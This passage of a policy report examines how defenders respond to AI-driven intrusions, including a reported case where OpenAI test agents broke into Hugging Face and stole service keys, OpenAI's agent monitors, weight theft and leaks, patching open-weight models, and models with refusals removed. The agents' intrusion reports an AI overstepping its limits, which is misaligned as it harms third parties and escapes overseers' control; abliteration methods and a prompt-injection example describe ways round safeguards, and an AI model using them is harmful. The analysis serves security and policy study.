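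That is a good argument for getting approval in advance, but it doesn't clearly favour open weights. An open model also needs preparation, because someone has to download it, find machines powerful enough to run it and check that it does the job. Hugging Face managed this in the middle of an incident, but distributing and running such models is its business. A hospital with two people in charge of security would probably find it easier to apply for approval in a quiet week than to keep a large model ready on its own computers. It might also hire a forensic firm that has already made either arrangement.

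#### Confidentiality

In-house analysis has a clearer advantage in protecting sensitive data. Attack logs can contain working passwords and private data, and the earlier version of Anthropic's programme required customers to let the company retain what they sent. Customers with a zero-retention agreement had to set up a separate workspace to take part. Replacing the stolen passwords reduces the danger, but it doesn't protect customer records or source code that may be in the same log.

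When the attacker is unknown, a victim that sends its logs to a model provider also risks giving them to the company whose model attacked it. If Hugging Face had tried OpenAI's models for the analysis, it would have handed evidence about the break-in to the company responsible. OpenAI did cooperate, and sending it the logs might have exposed the link sooner, but a victim can't count on that.

Intruders can also steal verified access, the usual weakness of an allowlist. According to OpenAI, the agents obtained dozens of keys for other companies' services from Hugging Face. If one of those keys had unlocked a model with relaxed filters, the agents could have used that model too. A provider can cancel a stolen key, which it can't do with a downloaded model, but the victim first has to notice the theft and report it.

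#### Depending on a provider's permission

"Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," Delangue told Forlini. Delangue has a business interest in saying this, since Hugging Face depends on open models, but the concern was real. A month earlier, in June, the US government's order had led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and defenders lost the models along with everyone else. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse the decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, who organised the letter and was once Facebook's head of security, said the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research".

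Verified access wouldn't have helped in that situation, since there was no model to access. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reported the argument that GLM-5.2 was filling the gap while American defenders went without. A copy that a company has already downloaded keeps working whatever its developer or a government later decides. This seems the strongest reason for a security team to keep a capable open model for emergencies, even if it normally uses a better closed one.

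A team could combine the two arrangements, using a closed model under verified access for most investigations and keeping an open model for logs too sensitive to send out or for times when the provider refuses. This is compatible with Hugging Face's advice to have a model ready in-house. The July case shows that such a fallback can be valuable, but it doesn't show that defenders need the weights of every leading model, because one adequate open model was enough.

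### What the providers changed

After the incident, OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme and encouraged other defenders to apply. This helps Hugging Face with the next attack, but OpenAI also in effect admitted that its ordinary service is too restrictive for some defensive work.

Anthropic has also expanded its programme, though it doesn't attribute the expansion to the Hugging Face case and may have been planning it anyway. The programme now has three tiers. Anthropic lists incident response and malware analysis among the uses of one tier, Defense Access. The programme includes Claude Mythos as well as Opus and Sonnet, starting with the versions released in autumn 2026. Individuals, such as independent researchers and volunteer maintainers of open-source software, can apply only for Defense Access. Applicants must give Anthropic details for an identity check, describe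 their security work and confirm that they have certain security controls in place. These conditions are probably manageable for a small organisation that applied before it was attacked, but a serious obstacle for one that didn't.

OpenAI's larger changes concern its own tests. A second model now reads agents' reasoning and actions during training and testing, and alerts staff to signs of dangerous behaviour. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, on-call staff were free to let the run continue. OpenAI is also setting clearer rules about who may stop a test and who may approve restarting it, and building tools to halt tests of a given kind across the company.

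OpenAI says that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitor's detection of this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so an unfamiliar incident will be harder to detect. Someone would also have had to act on the alert. On 27 June, OpenAI let the test continue even though its staff had correctly traced an alert to the agents.

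## What can still be done after closed weights are stolen or leaked

If an intruder had copied the weights of OpenAI's prototype before the company locked them away in July 2026, the copy would have kept running. A developer in that position can still find out what the thief took, close the way in, look for copies, try to get them removed, warn the people at risk and work out how dangerous the model is without its external safeguards. It can do the first two mostly by itself, but for the rest it needs help from websites, cloud providers, other companies or governments.

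### The record of thefts and leaks

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, public theft of model weights as of December 2025, and none seems to have come to light in the year since. The 2026 incidents that people called thefts were of other kinds. Reports of the intrusion into Claude Mythos Preview describe people using models, not copying their weights, though the intrusion may have exposed several other Anthropic models, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. The theft alleged in the OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026) was distillation.

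There may have been thefts that nobody has made public. In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed the company's technology. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024), OpenAI told its staff and board that April but not the public, because the hacker hadn't taken customers' data and seemed to have no ties to a government. The hacker apparently didn't get any models, but a company could keep quiet about stolen weights in the same way, and the American state laws would mostly allow this until somebody was hurt.

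A smaller case, arguably a theft, involved the image generator NovelAI. In November 2022, Anlatan, the company behind it, complained to Google that someone was using a Google service to distribute its leaked model files. The files reportedly came from a break-in at the company's code repositories the month before. A user's post on Hugging Face, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, reproduces the complaint. NovelAI's model was an adaptation of one that anyone could already download, which may be why the case rarely comes up in discussions of weight theft.

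The best-documented leaks, Miqu and Meta's LLaMA, seem to have come from people who already had legitimate access to the files.

### How LLaMA spread

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a set of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, Meta offered them to researchers at universities, government agencies and non-governmental organisations who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. On 3 March someone posted a torrent of the models on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* noted that someone also asked Meta on its GitHub page to add the torrent link there. People who download a torrent also pass pieces of it to each other, so there is no central server to switch off.

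The leaker had accidentally left a personal download link from Meta among the files. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn, found it while waiting for the torrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours. Meta's server delivered the same files at 220 megabytes per second. Presser publicized the link, and Meta closed it within two hours. Anyone who used it before then could have downloaded all four versions, about 236 GB at two bytes per weight, in about 18 minutes. Presser then copied the files to a storage service that charges nothing for downloads, and had a replacement download running 90 minutes later.

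Meta began asking websites to take the model down around 6 March. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face warned users not to upload the weights, according to *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* (Vice). In a copyright notice to GitHub dated 20 March, Meta (2023) named one repository, Presser's, and alleged that most of the copies other users had made of it also infringed, so GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories. These seem to have held a script for downloading the model, not the weights, so the notice made the weights harder to find but didn't delete them.

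GitHub restored the material after Presser's side filed a counter-notice arguing that copyright didn't protect it. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* later found no sign that Meta had taken further legal action. Meanwhile, users had run the largest version on a single data-centre processor and the 13-billion-weight version on a laptop, according to Mondaq's *Llama Drama*. Stanford researchers built a variant called Alpaca that could run on a phone.

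The leak is good evidence of how fast weights spread, but weaker evidence of what a determined developer could achieve. Meta had already given the files to many outsiders, told reporters after the leak that it stood by its release strategy, and soon began publishing its models for wider use. A company whose business depends on keeping its weights secret would probably pursue the leaker and sue the people who reposted the files, but it still couldn't recall the copies already shared by torrent.

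### Establishing what the thief copied

The developer starts with its own logs and those of any cloud provider that stored the weights. The amount of data that left the network is a useful clue, but it can mislead. A transfer of 150 GB might look like a failed attempt to steal a model with a trillion weights, which takes up 1,000 GB at one byte per weight. But the whole model would take up only about 144 GB if it were compressed to 1.15 bits per weight, as Brown and colleagues achieved on a small model.

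A leak by someone with access is usually easier to trace. The developer has a list of the people who could open the files, and each has an employer and probably a contract. Presser thought Meta could identify the LLaMA leaker by comparing the link in the torrent with the links it had sent out.

An intruder might have used a false identity or an employee's password, and might have deleted some of the logs. The developer also has to assume that the intruder took other things, such as the software that runs the model or documents about its filters, and may still have access to its systems. The developer will probably need help from a forensic firm and, if it suspects a foreign state, from an intelligence service. Theft by an outsider is harder to distinguish from a leak by an insider when a spy recruits an employee, because the logs then show only a trusted person doing what looks like ordinary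 work.

### Closing the route

After a leak, the developer can cancel the leaker's access and stop sending files to other recipients until it knows what happened. In the LLaMA case, this was straightforward but slow. Meta could have found the live link by opening the torrent, but it apparently disabled the link only after Presser had publicised it.

The usual argument for watching an intruder before acting is weaker when model weights are at stake. At the speed Presser got from Meta's server, copying a 1,000 GB model would take about 76 minutes. If the copying is still under way, the developer should probably cut the connection at once, even if this warns the intruder. Once the copy is complete, the developer has less to lose by watching, though the intruder may come back for the next model.

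If the thief got in through a partner that hosts the model, the developer needs that partner to close the route. *Deployment Corrections* advises developers to deal carefully with partners' access to weights for reasons like this. In the longer term, the developer can move its weights to hardware designed to prevent copying, which is one of the projects that Gekker and colleagues assess. These measures don't affect the copy that was already stolen.

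### Looking for copies

If the thief publishes the weights, finding them is fairly easy. The developer can search download sites, torrents and forums, and other people will probably report copies they find. The developer can then compare a suspect file with its own weights or look for a watermark. A private copy may leave only indirect signs, such as a cheap chat service that answers like the stolen model or a competitor that improves suspiciously quickly. Neither is strong evidence, since a model distilled from the original could explain both. An informer or an intelligence service may help more than any technical search.

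#### What cloud providers could do

Many thieves would have to rent computers to run a large model, and whoever owns those computers can switch them off. *Deployment Corrections* therefore treats computing power as a second point of oversight alongside the developer's own controls. In practice, the developer would give cloud providers a way to recognise its weights, such as a fingerprint of the files or the key to a watermark. Each provider would check its machines for a match. If it found one, it would suspend the customer to stop the thief from running the model there, preserve the evidence, and tell the developer and the police.

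Recognizing a stolen model is difficult, however. An ordinary file fingerprint stops matching as soon as the thief changes a single weight. More robust comparisons require access to the weights, but customers can encrypt their files, and some rent machines that hide the contents of memory even from the provider. Billing records and power consumption show that someone is running a large model, but thousands of honest customers do the same.

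Providers also promise customers not to look through their data. A hospital or a bank would object to a search of its files for somebody else's model. It seems more realistic for a provider to check a few customers when there is other evidence, such as a payment linked to the break-in or an internet address from the developer's logs. Some of the largest providers also build competing models, so a developer may prefer to give them a watermark key rather than a copy of the weights.

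#### A thief with one server

A thief may not need a cloud provider at all. A common type of AI server contains eight processors with 141 GB of memory each, or 1,128 GB in total. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each needs 1,000 GB, which leaves 128 GB for the text it is working on. The number of processors depends on how many bytes the thief uses per weight:

| Bytes per weight | Memory for a trillion weights | Processors with 141 GB needed |
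|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 GB | 15 |
| 1 | 1,000 GB | 8 |
| 0.5 | 500 GB | 4 |

Most individuals cannot afford such a server, but a company, a government or a successful criminal group can. If the server is in a private building, no provider can find the model or switch it off.

One server can answer only a limited number of requests at a time, so a thief who wants to run thousands of agents or sell the model to the public needs many servers. Further training can also take much more memory than running the model. Conventional methods need roughly 16 bytes per weight, or about 15 of these servers for a trillion weights, although methods that train only a small number of added weights need far fewer. Checks by cloud providers are therefore more likely to catch large operations than a small team that uses the model sparingly, even though such a team may be enough to find flaws in important software.

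### Getting copies removed

Once the developer finds a copy, it can ask the host to remove it. A copyright notice is the quickest legal tool. Under US law, a website that promptly removes material after a notice can avoid liability for hosting it, so many comply without waiting for a court. If the user who posted the material objects, the website can restore it unless the developer sues. Bengio and colleagues think that removal from GitHub and Hugging Face significantly hinders many casual wrongdoers, but that motivated ones can still find copies elsewhere.

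It isn't clear that copyright covers weights, since an automated training process produces them. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, lists copyright as protection for a model's code and trade secrecy for its weights. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* explains that developers in the EU might be able to rely on a separate right in databases, because European courts have interpreted "database" broadly.

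#### Trade secrets and criminal law

US law protects information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The weights of leading closed models comfortably meet this test, according to Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context*. Stealing a trade secret is also a federal crime, with heavier penalties if the thief intends to benefit a foreign government. An intruder has normally broken computer-crime laws as well. An employee who was allowed to open the files may not have broken those laws, but can still be guilty of stealing the trade secret.

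These laws are useful when the thief can be identified and lives where the police can reach them. Officers can then seize the server that holds the weights, and a company that knowingly uses the stolen model risks a lawsuit. But a foreign government is unlikely to hand over its own spies. If the thief publishes the weights, the thief is still liable, but the developer may lose some of its rights against other people, because a court might decide that a file on thousands of computers is no longer secret.

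A developer that publishes its own model has no secret to protect and has to rely on the licence. In 2026 Meta sent a legal notice to the small open-source project Heretic. AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* suggests that the dispute probably concerned Heretic's use of Llama weights, though the exact claims weren't public. A licence gives a developer some power over projects that operate publicly, but very little over criminals.

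#### Sanctions

A government can impose sanctions, which freeze the assets of a named person or company and forbid the government's own citizens and banks to deal with them. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table" in the dispute over Chinese models. Sanctions could seriously harm a company that wants to sell a service based on stolen weights, because it needs customers, payments and probably American suppliers. An intelligence agency needs none of these, and a government can't usefully sanction an anonymous forum user.

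#### Export controls

In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the list of goods and technology that need an export licence. The rule applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and excluded published weights, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). National Law Review explains that a closed model was also exempt if it was trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model, so the threshold would have risen as developers published models trained with more operations. A thief probably couldn't have lifted the control by posting the weights online, because the exclusion depended partly on a model's licence, as WilmerHale notes, and a thief has no right to grant one.

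The Trump administration rescinded the rule. According to Lawfare, the June 2026 order against Anthropic was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Lawyers dispute whether export controls apply to hosted models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats it as an open question whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner. The weights normally stay on American servers and only access crosses the border, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out. That question doesn't arise when a thief takes the weights themselves abroad, but a thief won't comply with a licence requirement.

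Export controls are more promising against the companies a thief depends on. The Commerce Department can immediately impose a licence requirement on a company by letter, and it has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. It could presumably also use them to stop a chip maker, and perhaps a cloud company, from supplying a suspected thief. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly argues that controls can still work for published models if applied at the right chokepoints. But a letter wouldn't affect a server the thief already owns, and buyers find ways around chip controls. For example, the US government accuses Moonshot of having used banned Nvidia chips.

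Controls on the weights themselves could also face a constitutional challenge in the US. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech. Someone who reposts a leaked model might therefore argue that the controls restrict free expression.

| Measure | What it can reach after a theft | What it can reach after open release | Where it fails |
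|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright notice | Websites and storage services with a copy | The same, if the user has broken the licence | Torrents, private machines, uncooperative foreign hosts |
| Trade secret and criminal law | The thief and those who knowingly use the copy | Crimes committed with the model, but not having it | Unknown thieves, and those whose government protects them |
| Sanctions | Named people and companies, and their business partners | The same, though the file stays available | Anonymous users, and agencies that need no foreign partners |
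| Export controls | Suppliers of chips and perhaps of cloud services | Suppliers only; US rules don't cover published weights | Hardware the thief already has, smuggled chips |

All these measures restrict law-abiding people the most. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution said after the LLaMA leak that the model was "relatively closed to the public at large, but accessible to every malicious actor". This is slightly oversimplified, because hobbyists ignored the licence too, but a careful company or university would have avoided the leaked files.

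### Warning people and testing the model again

The developer can issue warnings without knowing where the copy is. It might tell software makers that an attacker may now have a model good at finding flaws, or ask DNA synthesis companies to check unusual orders more carefully. The developer knows best what the model can do, but a government can more easily reach every power company and hospital, and may know who the thief is. A public warning also reveals to the thief that the developer has noticed the theft, and may encourage others to look for the file. Privately warning the most likely targets avoids most of these problems.

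The developer may also have to strengthen the filters on its own service. Bengio and colleagues note that people can use open weights to find vulnerabilities in similar closed models. Stolen weights should be at least as useful for finding vulnerabilities in the developer's own model.

The developer also has to test the model again without its safeguards, because earlier tests may have relied on a filter to catch dangerous answers. LLaMA had few safeguards to remove. When senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta in June 2023, they pointed out that LLaMA would write a message in which a supposed son asks for money, which ChatGPT refused to do (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

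Tests straight after a leak can also make a model look weaker than it is. In the first days, many people on Twitter concluded that LLaMA was bad because it rambled and repeated itself. Presser traced this to the settings in the code Meta had supplied, and got far better answers by making the model's choice of words less random and penalising repetition. Presser also expected that turning LLaMA into something like ChatGPT could take up to two years, but Stanford's Alpaca, a rougher attempt, appeared within weeks. A developer testing a leaked model therefore has to work as hard to get good results from it as a skilled thief would, and repeat the tests as methods improve. Outside specialists can help.

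Gekker and colleagues point out that a rival state could use stolen weights to make up for years of research. With such a thief, that loss is a bigger concern than misuse, and testing the model for dangerous answers won't measure it.

### A secret copy and a public one

If a thief publishes the weights, far more people will have them, and the developer can't get them back. But the developer can examine the file to learn exactly what it has lost, outside researchers can test the model and work on defences, and nobody has to decide whether to warn the public.

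If the thief keeps the weights secret, the police might recover them by seizing the only server that holds a copy, although they could hardly prove that no other copy existed. A thief who wants an advantage over others also has a reason to guard the file. But the developer may not learn of the theft for months, and the weights can still become public if the thief sells them, tries to blackmail the developer or has them stolen by someone else.

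Whether publication or a secret theft is worse depends on what the model can do. If it helps people make pathogens, publication is probably much worse, because each additional user might try to make one. If its main danger is finding flaws in software, a hostile intelligence service with a secret copy could break into systems for months before anyone knew to look for the flaws. Publication would bring more attackers, but it would also let defenders use the same model to find and start repairing the flaws.

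## Patching and withdrawing a model whose weights are public

A developer that publishes its model's weights may later discover that the model does something dangerous. It can then publish a fix or stop distributing the model, but neither step changes a copy that someone has already downloaded unless that person chooses to apply the fix or delete the copy.

### What a patch consists of

The most thorough patch is a new set of weights. The developer trains the model further to remove the flaw, and users download the new version to replace the old one. A developer can also publish a filter for users to install alongside the model. Sometimes new settings are enough, such as a different system prompt or a rule that the model may not open web links by itself. Presser, who had no connection to Meta, also patched LLaMA by changing how it selected words, which stopped it from rambling.

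When a user passes the model on to someone else, a repair made in its weights goes with it, but a filter or setting can easily get lost. Casper and colleagues still think releasing filters with an open model can be very valuable, even though users can switch them off.

### From discovery to adoption

Suppose a company has published a model that thousands of firms use to sort their email. A researcher finds that a hidden instruction in an incoming message can make the model forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

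The researcher can reproduce the flaw on a private copy and look for its cause without asking the company for anything. The company can confirm the flaw just as easily, but it can't find out whether anyone has already exploited it, because any logs are on the firms' machines.

A researcher who finds a flaw in a hosted model can tell the company privately, and the company can repair the model before anyone else hears about the flaw. If the model's weights are open, only the users can install the repair, so the company has to announce it publicly. Attackers can then learn from the announcement what to try on firms that haven't installed the repair. Makers of ordinary software that runs on customers' computers have the same problem.

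People other than the developer can also repair an open-weight model. A firm that can't wait for the developer's fix could fine-tune its own copy to ignore hidden instructions, then share the result. A customer of a hosted model can filter inputs and outputs, but usually has to wait for the developer to change the model itself.

*Project Greenhouse* (2026), which argues for releasing training materials as well as weights, points out that having only the weights severely limits how an organisation can change a model. If a flaw comes from the original training data, for example, a firm can't rebuild the model with better data unless the developer has released the training materials. The firm can keep training the copy it has, but the developer may stop publishing improved versions or publish them under a stricter licence.

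Once a repair exists, the company has to reach the model's users, but it has no list of them. It can put a warning on the download page, but a firm that has already downloaded the model has little reason to visit that page again. A firm that got the model inside another product may not know which model it is running.

A firm that hears about the patch still has to download the new weights, compress them again if its machines are small, and check that the model still sorts email properly. Its software may also be set to load one exact version of the model. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) lists this option among Hugging Face's protections against malicious models, presumably because it stops anyone from slipping an altered file into the firm's system. The same setting also keeps the repaired version out until someone changes it.

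OpenAI could return ChatGPT's users to the earlier GPT-4o in about a day without any of them installing anything. But it had delivered the flattering version the same way. A firm that runs its own copy of a model can keep the old version if an update is worse.

Bengio and colleagues write that developers of open-weight models can't guarantee that users will adopt updates. This is clearly right, but there seem to be no published figures on how many users install them. Adoption may be quicker where people use a model through a hosting company, because the company can install the patch for all its customers at once.

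The closest evidence concerns optional safeguards. A European watchdog found that only 3% of image tools on Hugging Face had any moderation, and that seven of nine leading ones would undress a woman from a plain prompt (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). The people who publish such tools may not want a filter, whereas most firms want to keep their email private, so the figure is a poor guide to how many firms would fix the email flaw. But it suggests that many people won't bother to install a filter that mainly protects someone else.

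### Flaws that derivative models inherit

Some firms will have fine-tuned the email model before anyone found the flaw. The developer's patch doesn't change their versions, which started from the old weights. Bengio and colleagues note that people who build an open-weight model into their own systems inherit its flaws, including weaknesses that attackers can exploit.

The maker of a derivative model can repeat the fine-tuning on the repaired weights. If the maker trained only a small set of added weights, attaching those to the repaired model and testing the combination may be enough. Fine-tuning can remove a flaw by accident or make it worse, so the original developer can't tell which derivatives are dangerous without testing them.

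There are often several people between the developer and the user. One adapts the model for lawyers, another compresses it to fit on a laptop, and a third builds it into an app. As Casper and colleagues point out, these people often live in different jurisdictions, and it is hard to establish who is accountable when something goes wrong. Any of them who has lost interest in the project can hold up a patch for everyone further along. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three passes on a patch 90% of the time, and the user installs it 90% of the time. If these events are independent, about 66% of users (0.9⁴) end up with the repaired model.

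### A million copies

Whether 90% adoption of a patch is good enough depends on whom the flaw hurts. Suppose a million people each run their own copy of a model, and 900,000 of them install the developer's patch. A thousand of the million are malicious, and none of them install it.

If the flaw is the one that leaks email, the patch reduces the number of honest users exposed to it from 999,000 to 99,000. Attackers then have far fewer inboxes to steal from, even though they haven't installed the patch themselves. Users also have a good reason to install it, since their own email would leak without it.

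If the flaw is that the model writes ransomware when someone disguises the request, the patch achieves very little. Most honest users never ask for ransomware, so it hardly matters whether they install the patch. The attackers keep the old version, and persuading more of the honest users to update makes no difference to that:

| Copies patched | Honest users with the old model | Malicious users with the old model |
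|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,000 | 1,000 |
| 900,000 | 99,000 | 1,000 |
| 990,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| 999,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The operator of a hosted model could have repaired it for all million users, including the thousand. Some of the thousand would have looked for another way round the safeguards or for another model, but they couldn't have kept using the unrepaired version.

Some casual malicious users probably install updates without thinking, and others first download the model after it has been patched. If the developer has replaced the files, these new users get the patched version by default, but Hugging Face lets them request an earlier version unless the developer deletes that too. A patch against misuse may therefore stop a few people, but not anyone who has read the announcement and wants the old model.

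Other users are careless, such as a company that runs a chat service for teenagers on the flawed model and neglects to patch it. A regulator can find that company and order it to act.

A useful rule for the developer is much harder to write. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, argues that a duty to prevent people from modifying a published model is technically infeasible because users run it on their own machines. A developer could comply with a duty to publish repairs and warn the public, but that would mostly help users who want to be protected.

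### What withdrawing gpt-oss-120b would achieve

If OpenAI found a serious flaw in its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, it could delete the model from its own page, and people would have to look for it elsewhere. Casper and colleagues accept that ending the supply can make a model much less accessible, but they see no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing copies they already have.

Casper and colleagues report over 3 million downloads of the model a month from Hugging Face, which is about 100,000 a day. At that rate, a two-week investigation before withdrawal would allow another 1.4 million downloads. Not all of these would come from new users, and the figure leaves out copies that people get from other sites.

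OpenAI released the model under the Apache licence, which lets anyone redistribute it. OpenAI therefore couldn't send websites copyright notices like those Meta sent after the LLaMA leak, at least not over copies shared by people who had followed the licence.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have tried to withdraw the model, so nobody has measured how many copies would survive, though some surely would. Because the release was irreversible, OpenAI had to judge the danger beforehand. It fine-tuned the model for harmful purposes and reported that these versions stayed below its threshold for high capability, according to Bengio and colleagues. If someone later finds a better way to bring out the model's abilities, OpenAI can revise its assessment but can't undo the release.

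### Models with their refusals removed

Many people modify published models to weaken their safeguards, which is the opposite of patching them. In 2024 Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small internal part of a model can determine whether it refuses a request. When they removed that part, the models became much more willing to answer. People call a model altered this way "abliterated".

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or "heretic", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published by the news site Transformer. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* gives a count of over 6,000 abliterated models this year, up from about 600 in 2024.

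The totals depend on how people count. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each, though a few very popular ones may account for much of that average. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers January 2024 to early March 2026 and separates 3,471 original uncensored models from 8,164 compressed versions of such models. Counting by tag also misses untagged models and may include some that still refuse a fair number of requests.

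These counts all measure supply, which has clearly grown. According to 10a Labs, removing refusals took a working knowledge of a model's internals until November 2025, when a free program called Heretic made it possible with a single command. People published about 89 new uncensored models a month in the 22 months before Heretic's release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it.

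The number of people who use these models to do harm is harder to estimate. Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals only "turns a model into an answering machine". 10a Labs examined 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious, such as those designed for fraud or for writing malware. The other 75% could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. These figures don't show whether anyone used the applications in an attack.

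### One removal

Hugging Face's content policy forbids content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", and content that attempts to generate malicious code. The company says it acts immediately against clear violations, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a copy kept by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. Another clause lets Hugging Face moderate other content case by case as machine learning changes, though ConductAtlas notes that the clause doesn't define the criteria.

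The policy doesn't settle what to do with most abliterated models. A model that answers every question will also answer questions about malware, but its maker may not have designed it for that.

In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose uploader had advertised it as abliterated for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker reported the removal on 11 November and found that the same uploader still offered another abliterated version of GLM-5.3. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it, and the uploader claimed it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Another uploader described a model as built for offensive cybersecurity and claimed to have tested it by having it write working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one such model and left others.

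Anyone can report a repository to Hugging Face, and the report opens a public discussion, as the company's *Moderation* explains. This lets others check how the company handles the complaint, but it could also draw attention to a dangerous model before the company decides what to do. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, notes in *Hugging Face* that the company says it removes models that breach its policies, and that people still report harmful uploads.

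Hugging Face also labels some models without removing them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found the label "Not-For-All-Audience" on 16.5% of the uncensored models in its sample. The label warns people who come across such a model by accident, but it might also help people who are looking for one.

If the company acts mainly on how uploaders advertise their models, uploaders can avoid this by choosing a less revealing name. The renamed model would work just as well in an attack, though someone searching for an attack tool might be less likely to find it.

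### What remains after a removal

The original uncensored models in 10a Labs' data had an average of 2.4 compressed versions each, mostly published by other people. But one account's 192 originals led to about 1,800 compressed versions, while many other originals presumably led to none. If Hugging Face deletes an original, the compressed versions remain on other accounts and sometimes on other sites, so 10a Labs argues that removing one repository does not make the model unavailable.

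10a Labs counted the copies and reasonably inferred from that number that the models persist after a removal. Hugging Face also has an opportunity, because only three accounts had published 52% of the compressed versions. One of these accounts, which had published 936 of them, has since disappeared from the site along with its models, and it is unclear who removed it. It would be useful to know how many of those 936 versions are still available elsewhere, and whether fewer people used them after the account disappeared.

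Civitai, a site for sharing image models, changed its policy in May 2025 and deleted at least 50,000 models made to imitate the appearance of real people. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, gave a reporter a list of the deleted models. The reporter found about 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

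So at most a tenth had reappeared on one of the most obvious alternative sites. Those 5,000 show that deletion by one site isn't enough. But most of the deleted models apparently didn't turn up there, which is some support for deletion, though they may have turned up elsewhere. Hugging Face could have blocked exact copies, though not altered ones, if Civitai had shared the files' fingerprints.

Some people are preparing for models to be taken down. Park (2026) reports in *LibreAGI* that a members' file-sharing archive had 33 entries on 30 November 2026, 23 of them models with their refusals removed. The archive gives members extra credit for storing the rarest models and publishes enough information for others to rebuild the collection if the site closes. It accepts only models whose licences it considers open enough, so copyright notices would probably have little effect on it.

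On 1 December, however, all 30 Hugging Face repositories that the entries came from were still online, so the archive had not yet kept a model available after its original repository was removed. It also holds only 23 altered models, compared with 6,500 on Hugging Face. The archive shows that people intend to keep such models available, but not yet that they can do so for years.

### Does removal still deter casual misuse?

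Copies in a members' archive don't help someone who searches Hugging Face, finds nothing and gives up. Bengio and colleagues had such people in mind when they called removal a significant barrier. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, similarly told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals can remove a model's safeguards themselves, but that offering the finished model to everyone is different.

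10a Labs provides some indirect support for this. The number of new GitHub applications using uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. The rise began to accelerate in mid-2025, months before Heretic made such models much more plentiful. It coincided with improvements to Ollama, a program that lets users download a model from its own library with one command. Of the applications, 43% mention Ollama in their instructions, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face.

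If people mostly use whatever is easiest to install, making a model harder to install should reduce its use. Removal would have to include libraries such as Ollama's as well as Hugging Face. But the timing could have other causes, since AI models also made it much easier in 2025 to write any kind of application. Comparing misuse before and after a large removal would be a much better test, but nobody seems to have done this.

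Casual users may also find substitutes that they don't have to download. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that lets customers question altered models, including a version of GLM-5.3, through a web browser. Hugging Face can't affect that service by deleting its own copy, but the company that runs it could block a customer, perhaps under a court order.

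Removing unrestricted models also has a drawback for defenders. According to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, Woodward accepts that these models help security professionals investigate flaws. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that such benefits outweigh the risks. Arditi would prefer a compromise in which researchers study how to customise models without removing nearly all their restrictions.

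GLM-5.2 was enough for Hugging Face to investigate the July intrusion, and there is no sign that the company needed a version with the refusals removed. A defender who does need one can make it with the same free tools that attackers use. Hugging Face could therefore probably delete models advertised for attacks without depriving defenders of much, though this may stop only the least determined attackers.

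## Safeguards that stay in the weights when a model is copied

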